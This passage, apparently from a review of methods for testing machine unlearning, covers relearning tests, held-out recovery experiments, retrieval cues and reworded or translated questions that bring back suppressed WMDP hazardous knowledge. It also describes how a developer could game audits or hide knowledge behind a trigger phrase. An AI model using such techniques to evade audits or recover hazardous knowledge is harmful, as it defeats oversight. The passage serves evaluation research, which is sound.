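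Tran and Woo tested it on classifiers that had to forget a random 30% of a collection of small photographs. The version with noise but no gradient ascent classified 88.1% of the retained images correctly, compared with 93.0% for a model never trained on the forgotten images, and the two were almost equal on new images. It also had one of the longer relearning delays. SALUN, an older method, had one too, but it left the classifier with only 56.9% accuracy on the retained images, so its delay could simply result from that damage.

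The method did not slow relearning in Tran and Woo's experiments on image generators. They tried to remove nudity from what a generator could produce, then retrained it on the concept using Adam, a standard optimiser, instead of plain gradient descent. Adding both the noise and the gradient ascent lowered the delay score of one existing unlearning method from 538 to 517 and that of another from 530 to 507, so the generators relearned slightly faster. After relearning, their images closely resembled the original model's. Tran and Woo attribute the difference to Adam, although they had also changed the type of model and the task.

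A long relearning delay is some evidence of removal if nobody trained the model to relearn slowly. But a developer who trains for delay can achieve it without removing anything, for example by raising the condition number, so a long delay then mostly shows that the training worked. The same problem arises when developers train a model to pass an audit of its internal activity. Testers therefore need relearning settings that the developer did not train against. Maximising delay also goes beyond the usual standard, which is to relearn at the same speed as a model that was never taught the material.

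### Resistance without obvious damage

Some newer methods slow relearning and leave general ability almost unchanged, which makes them harder to judge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that when an eight-billion-parameter model processed forget-set text, most of the variation in its activations was along a few directions. Existing unlearning methods mainly changed the activations along those directions, and relearning often reversed over 90% of these changes.

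Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, targets the directions with little variation. They combined it with an earlier technique and tested it on the WMDP computer-security questions. The unlearned model scored 64.7% on general knowledge, compared with 65.1% for the original. They then retrained it on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. It answered 31.6% correctly, while a model unlearned with RMU reached 54.6%. The original model had scored 57.6%.

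This is a large improvement, but their own theory explains it partly by slower learning. They estimate the share of a change that *T* relearning steps reverse as

$$1-e^{-c\sigma^2T},$$

where σ is how widely the original model's activations varied along that direction and *c* is a constant. If σ is a tenth as large, recovery takes a hundred times as many steps. By this formula, the change would eventually reverse, and the test may have stopped too soon to see it. Xiao and colleagues also argue that even unlimited training could not reliably restore these directions, because the updates from different examples cancel out. If that is right, the method may come closer to real removal. Much longer relearning runs would help to decide between the two explanations.

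### Collapse that looks like resistance

A network that unlearning has wrecked may also fail to recover the forgotten topic, because it can no longer answer questions about anything. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, offer a way to recognise such cases. TRIAGE measures how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the loss to each weight. For a set of texts *C*, the sensitivity *F* to a weight is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to it. The change from the original weights θ to the unlearned weights θ′ is

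$$\Delta(C)=\frac{\|F(C;\theta)-F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|}.$$

Ataee and Triantafillou calculate this for text about the forgotten topic, text about related topics that the model should keep, and general text. They call unlearning a "no-op" if it hardly changes any of the three, and "globally destructive" if the change on general text is at least three quarters of the larger of the other two. In a model with eight billion weights, RMU changed the sensitivities by 7.1% on the forgotten topics, 6.0% on related ones and 0.2% on general text. Gradient ascent changed them by 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%, respectively.

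They then retrained 11 unlearned versions of this model on 50 forget-set documents, using the same settings each time. The RMU version recovered 27 percentage points, averaged over biology and computer security. The table shows the biology results for some of the methods in percent, where guessing gives 25. ATU had almost no effect on this model.

| Model | General accuracy before relearning | Biology before relearning | Biology after relearning |
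|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.7 | 69.8 | not tested |
| RMU | 64.7 | 32.9 | 69.4 |
| NPO | 62.9 | 52.9 | 69.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.8 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Gradient difference | 24.0 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| ATU | 65.7 | 69.8 | 70.5 |

The number of points recovered can be a misleading measure of resistance to relearning. By that measure, gradient ascent and ATU are the most resistant, but gradient ascent had reduced the model to guessing on every subject, and ATU had left nothing to recover. NPO recovered fewer points than RMU only because it had lost fewer, and both regained nearly all their lost biology accuracy.

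Even collapse does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Gradient ascent had also reduced Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, to near chance on general questions, yet the same relearning brought back 16.5 points on the forgotten topics. Ataee and Triantafillou used only one relearning set-up, so the other collapsed models might also recover under different settings. They compare methods at a fixed amount of training and make no claim about how robust any method is in absolute terms.

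### Knowledge behind a trigger

A developer could also train a model to use certain knowledge only when the input contains a trigger phrase. If the examples used for relearning lack the phrase and do not activate the stored knowledge, the model may have to learn the facts from scratch, about as slowly as a model that was never taught them. Anyone who knew the phrase could still access the stored knowledge.

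Qi and colleagues found a similar effect that was probably accidental. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard test format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version no longer had this weakness but reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions.

Testers should vary the format of the questions before and after relearning. They cannot try every possible phrase, so a savings test can't rule out a secret trigger. Records of how the developer trained the model may be more useful for this than further relearning.

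### Controls for general slowing

The first control is to repeat the test over a range of learning rates, training methods and seeds. The never-taught model needs the same number of runs, because the best of 40 will usually look faster than the best of five. The training methods should include updating all the weights and only a small added set, since Qi and colleagues found that this choice also affected TAR's results. In a related test of whether fine-tuning removes refusals, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran 40 trials for each model and method and counted only those in which general ability fell by at most a tenth.

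Researchers should also test general ability before relearning begins, to catch models that have already collapsed. The test should include subjects close to the forgotten one. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiment, RMU lowered the model's score on general questions by only one percentage point. But the model answered 58 of 100 standard computer-security questions correctly, while models that unlearning had barely changed answered about 80 correctly.

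Normal answers do not guarantee a normal ability to learn, as Rosati and colleagues' alteration shows. Testers can check learning directly by teaching both models new facts that neither has seen. Suppose an unlearned model relearns the forget set in 40 steps and a never-taught model learns it in 42. Savings are about 5%, which looks like removal. But the unlearned model then takes 38 steps to learn some unrelated facts that the never-taught model learns in 12. It is about 3.2 times slower at learning in general, so without the old knowledge it should have needed about 133 steps for the forget set. Dividing one ratio by the other gives

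$$\frac{40/42}{38/12}\approx0.30,$$

which corresponds to savings of about 70%.

This adjustment is an illustration, not an established metric. It assumes that the damage multiplies every learning time by the same factor. The damage might instead add a fixed 26 steps of repair to any new task. Without the repair, the forget set would then have taken 14 steps, and the ratio would be 14/42, or 0.33. The two assumptions give similar ratios here, but they can differ greatly for a longer task. If the forget set took 100 steps against 105, the ratio would still be 0.30 under the multiplying assumption but 0.70 under the fixed one. Papers that report the ratio should therefore also report all four step counts.

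A test that uses only new facts from a distant subject will also miss resistance that affects only the forgotten topic, which is the kind TAR's simulated fine-tuning is designed to produce. The test should therefore include invented facts on that topic in the same form as the forgotten ones. If the unlearned model learns these unusually slowly but learns other subjects at a normal speed, something is blocking learning on that topic, and slow relearning of the forget set is no longer good evidence of removal.

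## Relearning some facts and testing the others

A savings test trains a model on the same facts it is then tested on. Any working model will eventually answer correctly, so the only evidence is how fast it learns, which also depends on the training settings and on anything the developer did to slow learning down. Some researchers instead train the unlearned model on part of the forget set, or only on other data, and test it on the facts they left out. If the facts are independent, learning that Orla Venn was born in Lisbon doesn't help a model with anyone else's birthplace. If the training also brings back other people's birthplaces, the model must still have had them. Testers can measure this recovery as ordinary accuracy, without counting training steps.

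### Why relearning some associations can restore others

Researchers saw this kind of recovery in small networks long before work on machine unlearning began. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network on 100 random associations, each linking one string of ten binary digits to another. After 1,300 passes, the network had learned them all. They then trained it for 400 passes on only five new associations, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original 100, the other 50 improved almost as much in the early passes. The result was similar when they retrained it on only ten.

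Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that the network spreads each association over many weights, and each weight serves many associations. Learning the five new associations moved the weights away from a setting that suited all 100 original ones. Retraining on some of the originals pushes the weights back towards that setting, which helps the network recall the rest. Hinton and Plaut liken this to correcting pictures from a camera that has gone out of focus. Someone who compares one blurred photograph with an earlier sharp one of the same scene can work out how to correct the camera's other blurred pictures.

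A network with a single output, which just adds up its weighted inputs, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose it once answered two associations perfectly, and forgetting then shifted its weights in a random direction. Relearning the first association corrects only the part of the shift that lies along its input pattern. If the two input patterns are at an angle φ to each other, the expected squared error on the second association falls from *E* to

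$$E\,(1-\cos^2\varphi).$$

Relearning one association does not help another if their input patterns are at right angles, because cos φ is zero. For random strings of zeros and ones, cos φ is about one half, so relearning one association removes about a quarter of the expected error on another, however long the strings are. If the inputs are instead +1 and −1, long random strings are nearly at right angles, and relearning one association barely helps another. But these small effects add up, so in a network with 100 weights, relearning 50 such associations removes about half of the expected error on each of the others.

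*Free-Lunch Learning* names the effect and proves that distributed storage must produce it in simple networks, and that it becomes more likely as the number of weights grows. The relearned material may not have to come from the original set. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, showed that training a network on new, unrelated associations can usually improve its imperfect recall of old ones. There is some evidence from people too. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, describe an experiment in which people learned a scrambled keyboard layout and partly forgot it. Relearning some letters improved their performance on the others, although not every study of this kind has found the effect.

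Whether relearning some associations also improves the others (a "free lunch") depends on how the network forgot. Stone and Jupp proved that if forgetting shrinks all the weights towards zero, relearning some associations makes the others worse on average. Suppose every weight halves, which also halves every answer. Relearning one set of associations restores to full strength the part of the weights that produces their answers. That part also affects the answers to the other associations, and the rest of the weights, still at half strength, no longer fully offset its effect. In simulations with 100 weights and two sets of 50 associations, relearning one set roughly doubled the squared error on the other.

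Some unlearning methods, including the one Tran and Woo designed to delay relearning, work largely by shrinking weights. After such a method, a test on held-out facts might show no recovery even if much of the old solution remained.

Random drift is also a poor model of unlearning in a large network. Relearning a few hundred facts would do little to reverse random shifts in billions of weights. But an unlearning method applies the same procedure to the whole forget set, so it may create a single block on all the facts. Undoing the block for some facts would then undo it for the others.

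### Deeb and Roger's experiment

Deeb and Roger built their test on this idea. They assembled four sets of facts that a model could not work out from one another. The first covers the exact years of twentieth-century events. The second uses MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, sorted into categories with little in common so that a model could be trained on some categories and tested on another. The third comes from WMDP. The original collection included the same question about a program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee twice, so training on one copy would reveal the answer to the other. Deeb and Roger removed such pairs, along with questions that tested skills, and kept 785 of 3,260 questions. The fourth set consists of random birth years for invented people.

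They divided each set into five parts of 157 facts and applied unlearning to all five. They then retrained the model on four parts, or 628 facts, and tested it on the fifth. Because the facts were independent, the model could be retrained far more than in earlier relearning tests without being re-taught the held-out answers. They trained for six passes at each of six learning rates, averaged the scores over two choices of the held-out part, and reported the best result. Picking the best of many results raises the score slightly, which may partly explain why even their never-taught model scored a few points above chance.

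The unlearning used plain sentences, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975". The retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, which for this fact offered 1975, 1978, 1971 and 1973. Changing the format is fair because an unlearning method should remove the fact and not just one way of expressing it. The change also prevents a model from passing the test just by having lost particular sentences.

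Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, mainly on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%. Their measure was

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's held-out accuracy after retraining}}{\text{original model's held-out accuracy after retraining}}.$$

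For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The rate is not corrected for guessing, but 88% is far above what guessing could produce. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a model that only guessed would get about 25% right and have a recovery rate of 31%.

The methods may have left facts recoverable because they also had to preserve the model's other abilities. To test this, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the set of years until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years. Removing the retain set from the objective often made no difference either. They also ran the test on a model protected by RepNoise, and after a longer search over training settings they recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the original model.

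Deeb and Roger checked whether the test could detect knowledge that was certainly still there. They taught a model the invented birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left whatever the first half had stored in place. They used other people's birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. After unlearning, accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the others. After retraining on some of the hidden birthdays, the model correctly answered 83% of the hidden birthdays left out of retraining.

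The test can find knowledge that a model has hidden separately for each person, at least when the hiding is confined to the upper layers. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, because relearning some facts would then leave the others hidden. A high recovery rate is therefore much stronger evidence that the knowledge remains than a low rate is that it is gone.

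### Invented facts that did not come back

The invented birthdays gave a different result when the unlearning methods could change the whole network. Recovery was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on incorrect answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate that low is close to guessing and to the never-taught model's score, so the test found almost nothing left to recover after those two methods.

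An earlier version of the study reported the opposite. A reviewer's question about repeated names led Deeb and Roger to discover that some invented people appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery seen with those two methods disappeared.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a network, which later training can easily reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will make unlearning methods look better than they are. TOFU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, works this way. It fine-tunes a model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Zhou's and Kaleem's experiments also used invented facts and fine-tuning, so the same reservation applies to them.

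Another possible explanation is that the birthdays were random. A model has to memorise each one separately, which might make each easier to remove and might also stop recovery from spreading to the others. If recovery doesn't spread, the test could miss birthdays that were still there. Roger considers this plausible but points out that the exact years of historical events also seem unrelated, and they came back about as readily as the other pretrained facts. The experiment with frozen layers also casts doubt on this explanation, since hidden birthdays did come back there. Mixing invented birthdays into a model's pretraining text would help distinguish the two explanations.

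Deeb and Roger recommend testing on knowledge learned in pretraining, although a model that never learned it is usually unavailable for comparison. Their warning about testing on facts taught after pretraining is based on only one set of invented facts.

### Training only on the retain set

A tester can more fully avoid re-teaching by using none of the forget set. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to make training never-taught models practical. In their main experiment, a network learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then had to forget 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures it had learned from.

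Siddiqui and colleagues found almost no difference between unlearned and never-taught models on typical pictures of aeroplanes. A never-taught model has still seen 4,500 other aeroplanes, so it recognises a typical one without having trained on that picture, which leaves nothing to relearn. The researchers therefore chose the 500 most unusual aeroplanes, using published scores of how consistently networks classify each picture. The never-taught model labelled just under half of these correctly.

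After unlearning with SCRUB or several other methods, accuracy on the unusual aeroplanes was also around 50%, which looks like ideal forgetting. The researchers then trained the networks for ten passes on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the never-taught model's accuracy barely changed. The retain set cannot have taught the networks how to label these pictures, since the same training didn't help the never-taught model, so something specific to the forgotten pictures must have survived unlearning.

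The never-taught model improved a little when the relearning data included 10 or 100 of the forgotten aeroplanes, because unusual aeroplanes have some features in common. When Siddiqui and colleagues drew the 500 unusual pictures from all ten classes, this improvement disappeared, and many unlearned models still recovered to nearly 100%. They found the same pattern with a larger network and on two other image collections.

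The camera comparison fits these results well. The original network learned the retained and forgotten pictures together, so one setting of its weights suited both. If unlearning moves the weights only a short way from that setting, training on the retained pictures can move the weights back. Consistent with this, recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retained pictures with ones the original network had never trained on.

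Siddiqui and colleagues also measured how far each method had moved the weights, by taking the square root of the summed squared changes. Methods that moved them a short way, such as SCRUB, were easy to reverse, and those that moved them further were harder to reverse. The researchers then mixed the original model's weights in varying proportions with those of the unlearned and never-taught models, and tested each mixture. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original and never-taught models, which suggests that the two are separate solutions, but it did not collapse between the original and SCRUB models.

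The researchers used this finding to design three new unlearning methods. One adds random noise to all the weights and then repairs the network on the retain set. Another rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than existing methods. The third created a region of poor accuracy between the original and unlearned models but moved the weights less. It was less effective, so distance seems to be the better predictor of resistance to relearning.

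But the distance the weights move does not measure how much knowledge was removed, because swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, moves the weights without changing any output. A method that rewards distance could in principle move the weights and leave the knowledge intact. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, so damage to the network may explain some of their resistance. Other methods, including one that uses weight decay, shrink the weights, and by Stone and Jupp's argument, shrinking alone could weaken held-out recovery.

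### Loosely related text

Language models can recover forgotten facts when trained on text that only touches on the same topic. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a model unlearn facts about ten of TOFU's invented authors, then trained it on questions and answers that never mentioned certain book titles. One author's books included *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, the model completed the list of books with "Tensor Law". After relearning on text that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, it correctly gave *Le Petit Sultan*.

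They did the same with a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, using excerpts from the novels with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. In both experiments, the missing words came back in over 70% of cases if the unlearning had been light. Recovery was weaker after longer unlearning. On TOFU, it also declined if relearning went on for more than 40 steps, so a tester who checked only at the end of relearning might miss it.

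In another test, Hu and colleagues trained unlearned models on general public information related to 15 WMDP questions, after checking that it did not answer any of the test questions. A language model graded answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. A version unlearned with gradient ascent scored 1.27 before this training and 6.2 after it. Some of that rise may not be recovered knowledge. The unlearned model had been producing broken text, so training on any ordinary prose might have raised its grades by making its answers more fluent.

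A more controlled experiment shows what makes recovery easier. Hu and colleagues made a model memorise long lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then trained it on portions of the lists that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often the model then continued with "Mark" across 100 test prompts.

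| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The relearning text never contained "Mark" after "Anthony", so the model must have kept the link between them. "Mark" is a common name that a model might produce by chance, but the results of zero for a pair that appeared only once suggest that it rarely did. Unlearning had made both names less probable without breaking the association, and raising the probability of "Anthony" also brought back "Mark". Stronger associations returned more easily.

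### Shared topic or shared sentence form

These results suggest that relearning works best when the new text is about the forgotten topic. BLUR, a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, seemed to confirm this. It sorts relearning texts into three levels of relevance, and the more relevant texts restored more of the forgotten knowledge. But in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that some models had received more updates than others, because each had trained for one pass through its text and the sets of text differed in size. When they gave every model the same number of updates and took its best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter.

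The researchers suspected that the form of the sentences was what mattered. In TOFU, they chose questions that give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the full name. For an author born in Kuwait City in 1956, the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After unlearning, they trained one copy of the model on other questions about the same authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. They trained another on questions that asked for full names in the same way, but about different authors.

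Yoon and colleagues measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. Compared with the target questions, questions about other authors scored 0.45 and questions about the same authors scored 0.23. The text about other authors, which was closer in form, restored the forgotten names far better under all three unlearning methods in the study. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it restored some of the names within a few updates, while the text about the same authors restored none, however long the relearning lasted.

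This is especially striking because the text about the same authors contained their names. A sentence about where Al-Kuwaiti was born includes the name that the target question asks for, yet it did not help the model answer with that name. The text about other authors contained none of the target names, so its success is hard to explain as re-teaching.

Yoon and colleagues looked for the reason in the wording of the answers. Every answer begins with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. During unlearning, the error on the shared phrase grew faster than the error on the names. Making the phrase improbable makes every target answer improbable, so the method can meet its objective largely by suppressing the phrase. Relearning the phrase with other authors' names makes it probable again, and the model then produces the old names. Training on the text with the same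 form also changed the weights in a direction closer to the one produced by training on the forgotten answers.

If this is right, unlearning a varied set of sentences should leave less to recover. The researchers had a language model rephrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rephrased questions, relearning restored none of the names. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the other authors, with an average score of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 without rephrasing. Both scores are low, so unlearning did considerable damage either way. Rephrasing may have made the method act on the names directly, but the names could still be present and suppressed in a way that this kind of relearning did not undo.

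Failure to recover facts by retraining on text about the same topic is weak evidence that they were removed. The relearning data should include sentences of the same form as those in the forget set, as well as other forms. Deeb and Roger's result shows that matching the unlearning format is not always necessary, since they unlearned sentences and retrained on multiple-choice questions. But their relearning and test questions had the same form.

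### Relearning without real data

*Source-Free Class Relearning* describes a test that uses no training images, retained or forgotten. The test involves only an image classifier's last layer, which turns the network's internal activity into class labels. The tester generates random lists of numbers to stand in for the activity an image would produce and feeds them to this layer. The lists that the layer assigns most confidently to a retained class serve as examples of that class. The tester relabels the least confident ones as the forgotten class, then trains only the last layer on both groups. Real images are used only at the end, to check whether the network now recognises the forgotten class.

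The rest of the network does not change, so any success depends on how it already represents images. But success does not prove that the network kept anything from its training on the class. The table shows average results, in percent, over the ten classes of CIFAR-10 for one type of network. The last column subtracts the never-taught model's gain from each method's gain.

| Model | Forgotten class before | Forgotten class after | Other classes after | Gain beyond never-taught |
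|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taught | 0.0 | 32.7 | 92.4 | – |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 33.2 | 91.1 | 0.5 |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0 | 23.1 | 86.3 | −9.7 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 95.2 | 90.8 | 62.5 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1 | 96.2 | 88.2 | 62.4 |

The never-taught model came to recognise a third of the images in a class it had never seen. An unfamiliar image tends to produce activity that the last layer can't classify with confidence, so labelling the uncertain region as "horse" will catch many horses, even in a network that has never trained on one. SCRUB recovered about as much. DELETE and Bad Teacher are different, because their networks still grouped the forgotten images in a way the never-taught network did not.

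SCRUB does well here but badly in the test by Siddiqui and colleagues, where training on the retain set reversed its unlearning almost completely. A method can therefore pass one held-out test and fail another. Here, the method has to remove a whole class, and relearning changes only the last layer. In the test by Siddiqui and colleagues, it has to remove 500 unusual members of a class that the network still knows, and relearning changes the whole network.

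### Gains in models that never had the knowledge

Language models can also improve on facts they were never trained on. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, which should not have happened if the facts were independent.

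Phi-1.5 had nothing to recover, so it must have learned something from the training questions that helped it answer the others. Feng and colleagues put this down to spurious correlations in the benchmark. One might be that an author called Al-Kuwaiti is likely to come from Kuwait. The training questions may also have helped directly by covering the same authors. Each author had ten questions, so a random choice of 500 would include at least one question for roughly 94% of the authors, unless the split kept each author's questions together.

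Someone who ran the same test on an unlearned model without knowing this might have attributed the whole rise to hidden knowledge. Feng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tests can introduce the information they are supposed to detect, and they raise a similar objection to tests that use optimised prompts. They argue that evaluators should add as little information as possible and report how much they allow.

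They also found that the result can depend on how a multiple-choice answer is read. After relearning, unlearned models regained most of their accuracy on the WMDP biology questions when the most probable letter from A to D was taken as the answer. When the answer was the option whose full text had the highest average probability, accuracy did not recover in the same way, particularly after NPO. This is a good reason to report both measures. But a model that reliably picks the right letter on held-out questions must be using either knowledge or some shortcut in the questions, because the letter itself contains no information about biology.

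Shortcuts are unlikely to explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training an RMU model on five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. The model answered about 400 more questions correctly, and five examples can hardly have taught it that many answers. They could have taught it a general habit that improves guessing, but only a comparison with a model that lacks the knowledge would show how much such a habit raises accuracy.

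That comparison also answers the objection more generally. The tester gives a never-taught model the same relearning data, with the same settings and the same number of attempts, and subtracts its gain:

$$\text{excess recovery}=(U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}})-(N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose relearning raises *U*, the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts, from 30% to 70%, and *N*, the never-taught model's accuracy on the same facts, from 30% to 45%. The gains are 40 and 15 points, so the excess is 25 points. The never-taught model had no earlier knowledge of the facts, so its 15-point gain comes from what the relearning data can teach through shortcuts, related facts or practice with the format. Only the 25-point excess is evidence that something survived unlearning.

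Subtracting the never-taught model's score can also change how complete a recovery looks. If the original model scores 80% after the same training and the unlearned model scores 70%, Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 70/80, or 88%. Measured from the never-taught model's 45%, the unlearned model has regained (70 − 45)/(80 − 45), or 71%, of the accuracy that comes from knowing the facts. Deeb and Roger made this comparison for their invented birthdays, where the never-taught model gained very little, but they had no such model for the pretrained facts. Some of the 88% may therefore come from general improvement at answering the questions, though their filtering of related facts should have kept that part small.

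Subtraction makes the result noisier because it combines four measurements. With 157 held-out questions, each accuracy in the example has a standard error of nearly 4 points. If the errors were independent, the 25-point excess would have a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 40 points. Both models answer the same questions, which usually narrows the interval, but differences between training runs widen it. Testers should repeat the experiment with different splits and several never-taught models, as they would in a savings test.

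The formula can also mislead when the two models start at different levels. Suppose an unlearned model scores 10% on four-option questions, a never-taught model scores 25% by guessing, and both reach 45% after relearning. The excess is 15 points, but the unlearned model ends up no better than the never-taught one. Its below-chance starting score is suspicious in itself, but the relearning result does not show that it can use whatever knowledge it kept to answer correctly. Publishing the accuracies before and after relearning lets readers distinguish this case from one in which the unlearned model finishes well ahead.

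Pretrained facts have no never-taught model for comparison, but a tester can still estimate how much the relearning data helps with unknown facts. After retraining a model on the years of some events, the tester could ask it for the years of events that happened after its pretraining data ends. The model can't have known those years, so any gain on them comes from better guessing. This control is rougher than a never-taught model because recent events may be easier or harder to guess than older ones, but it requires no new pretraining.

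## Retrieval cues and readings of the model's internals

Relearning changes the weights that the tester wants to examine, so re-teaching is a persistent problem. A retrieval cue changes only the input, and a tester can read a model's internal activity without training the model. Both tests are quicker than relearning, but a cue can give the answer away, and either test can miss knowledge that remains.

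### Cues in human memory

Tulving and Pearlstone tested 929 high-school students in Toronto. Each student heard one recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words, sorted into categories of one, two or four words. Each category's name came before its words, and the students knew they had to remember only the words. Half of each class then received answer sheets with the category names, and the other half received sheets with numbered blank lines.

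The category names helped most on the list of 48 words from 48 categories. Students who saw the names recalled about 35 words, and students who saw blank lines instead recalled about 16. On the list of 12 words from three categories, the difference was too small to be reliable. The students who had seen blank lines then took a second test with the category names, and their scores rose on every list except that 12-word list. They had not heard the words again before the second test, so the extra words they recalled must have been in memory during the first.

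A student who sees "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it from the list. To estimate how often this happened, Tulving and Pearlstone used published records of the words people give when they hear a category name. On one 24-word list, students given the category names wrote down 3.1 more words than students without them. Guessing would have made about 0.16 of those words correct, but the gain was 1.7 correct words. The people in the published records had never heard the list, so they served the same purpose as a never-taught model.

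Seeing the category names helped students remember words from more categories, but not more words from each category they remembered. When students remembered anything from a category of two or four words, they remembered an average of 2.32 words, whether or not they had seen its name.

An experiment on deliberate forgetting is closer to unlearning. Woodward and Bjork (1971), in *Forgetting and Remembering in Free Recall*, told people after each word whether to remember or forget it, then unexpectedly asked them to recall all the words at the end. People recalled very few of the words they had been told to forget, so those words seemed to be gone from memory. But when the lists consisted of categories, people recalled the words they had been told to forget quite well if the same category also contained words to remember.

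A cue can be strongly related to the answer and still fail to help recall. In *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, Thomson and Tulving (1970) had people study words such as BLACK next to a weakly related word such as "train". People recalled 18.3 of 24 words when the test included these weak cues. On a later list, some of them unexpectedly got no cues and recalled 7.1 words. Others got strongly related cues they had not studied, such as "white" for BLACK, and recalled about 5.5. The same strong cues did help people who had studied the words alone, raising their recall from about 11 words to more than 16.

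Thomson and Tulving explain this by encoding specificity, the idea that a cue works only if the person stored the item in relation to it. The new cues might have surprised and confused people, so in another experiment Thomson and Tulving labelled them as new. People still recalled fewer words with the new, strong cues (33%) than with the weak cues they had studied (73%). The rule may not be absolute, because the strong cues helped a little in the first experiment. Thomson and Tulving suspect that some people had ignored the weak cues while studying.

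### What makes a fair cue for a model

A fair cue for an unlearned model points to the answer without containing it, and it must not work on a model that was never taught the answer. "She was born in the capital of Portugal" is unfair because it gives away Orla Venn's birthplace. The problem with "She was born in a European port" is less obvious, but if only four of the twelve possible cities fit, a never-taught model that uses the hint will guess correctly a quarter of the time instead of a twelfth. The hint supplies log₂(12/4), or about 1.6 bits, of the 3.6 bits in the answer.

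A better cue might mention that she is a violinist who studied in Vienna, if the original training text included those details next to her birthplace. These details should not help a never-taught model choose among the cities. If they do, the tester can subtract that model's gain from the unlearned model's gain, as in the formula for excess recovery.

Encoding specificity suggests taking cues from the text that originally taught the fact. This has some support, since Calderon and colleagues found that models can often complete a source passage but fail to answer a question about it. However, the unlearning procedure may have used the same text, and would then have suppressed the most familiar wording most strongly. Testers should try both the original context and wordings far from anything in the forget set, since one cue may work where another fails.

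### Rewording and translating the questions

In 2024, Aengus Lynch and colleagues proposed eight ways to test whether unlearning is robust, including translating the questions. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) adapted some of these tests to cases where the tester can only ask the model questions. Doshi and Stickland reworded questions, for example as poems or without technical terms, translated them into other languages, and placed five solved questions on another subject before the real one.

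They tested RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, and reported accuracy gains of up to 1,750%. The largest gain came from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned computer security with LLMU. Its accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8% when the questions were in Farsi, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The low scores are mostly due to questions the models did not answer. Doshi and Stickland also give each model's accuracy on only the questions it answered, and dividing the overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions the model answered. The table shows three Llama results in percent, before and after the most effective change to the questions.

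| Method, subject and change | Accuracy on all questions | Share answered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, computer security, in Farsi | 1.0 → 17.8 | 2 → 38 | 51.4 → 46.8 |
| LLMU, biology, in Hindi | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 59.4 → 48.6 |
| RMU, biology, after five solved maths questions | 10.8 → 21.3 | 36 → 70 | 29.6 → 30.4 |

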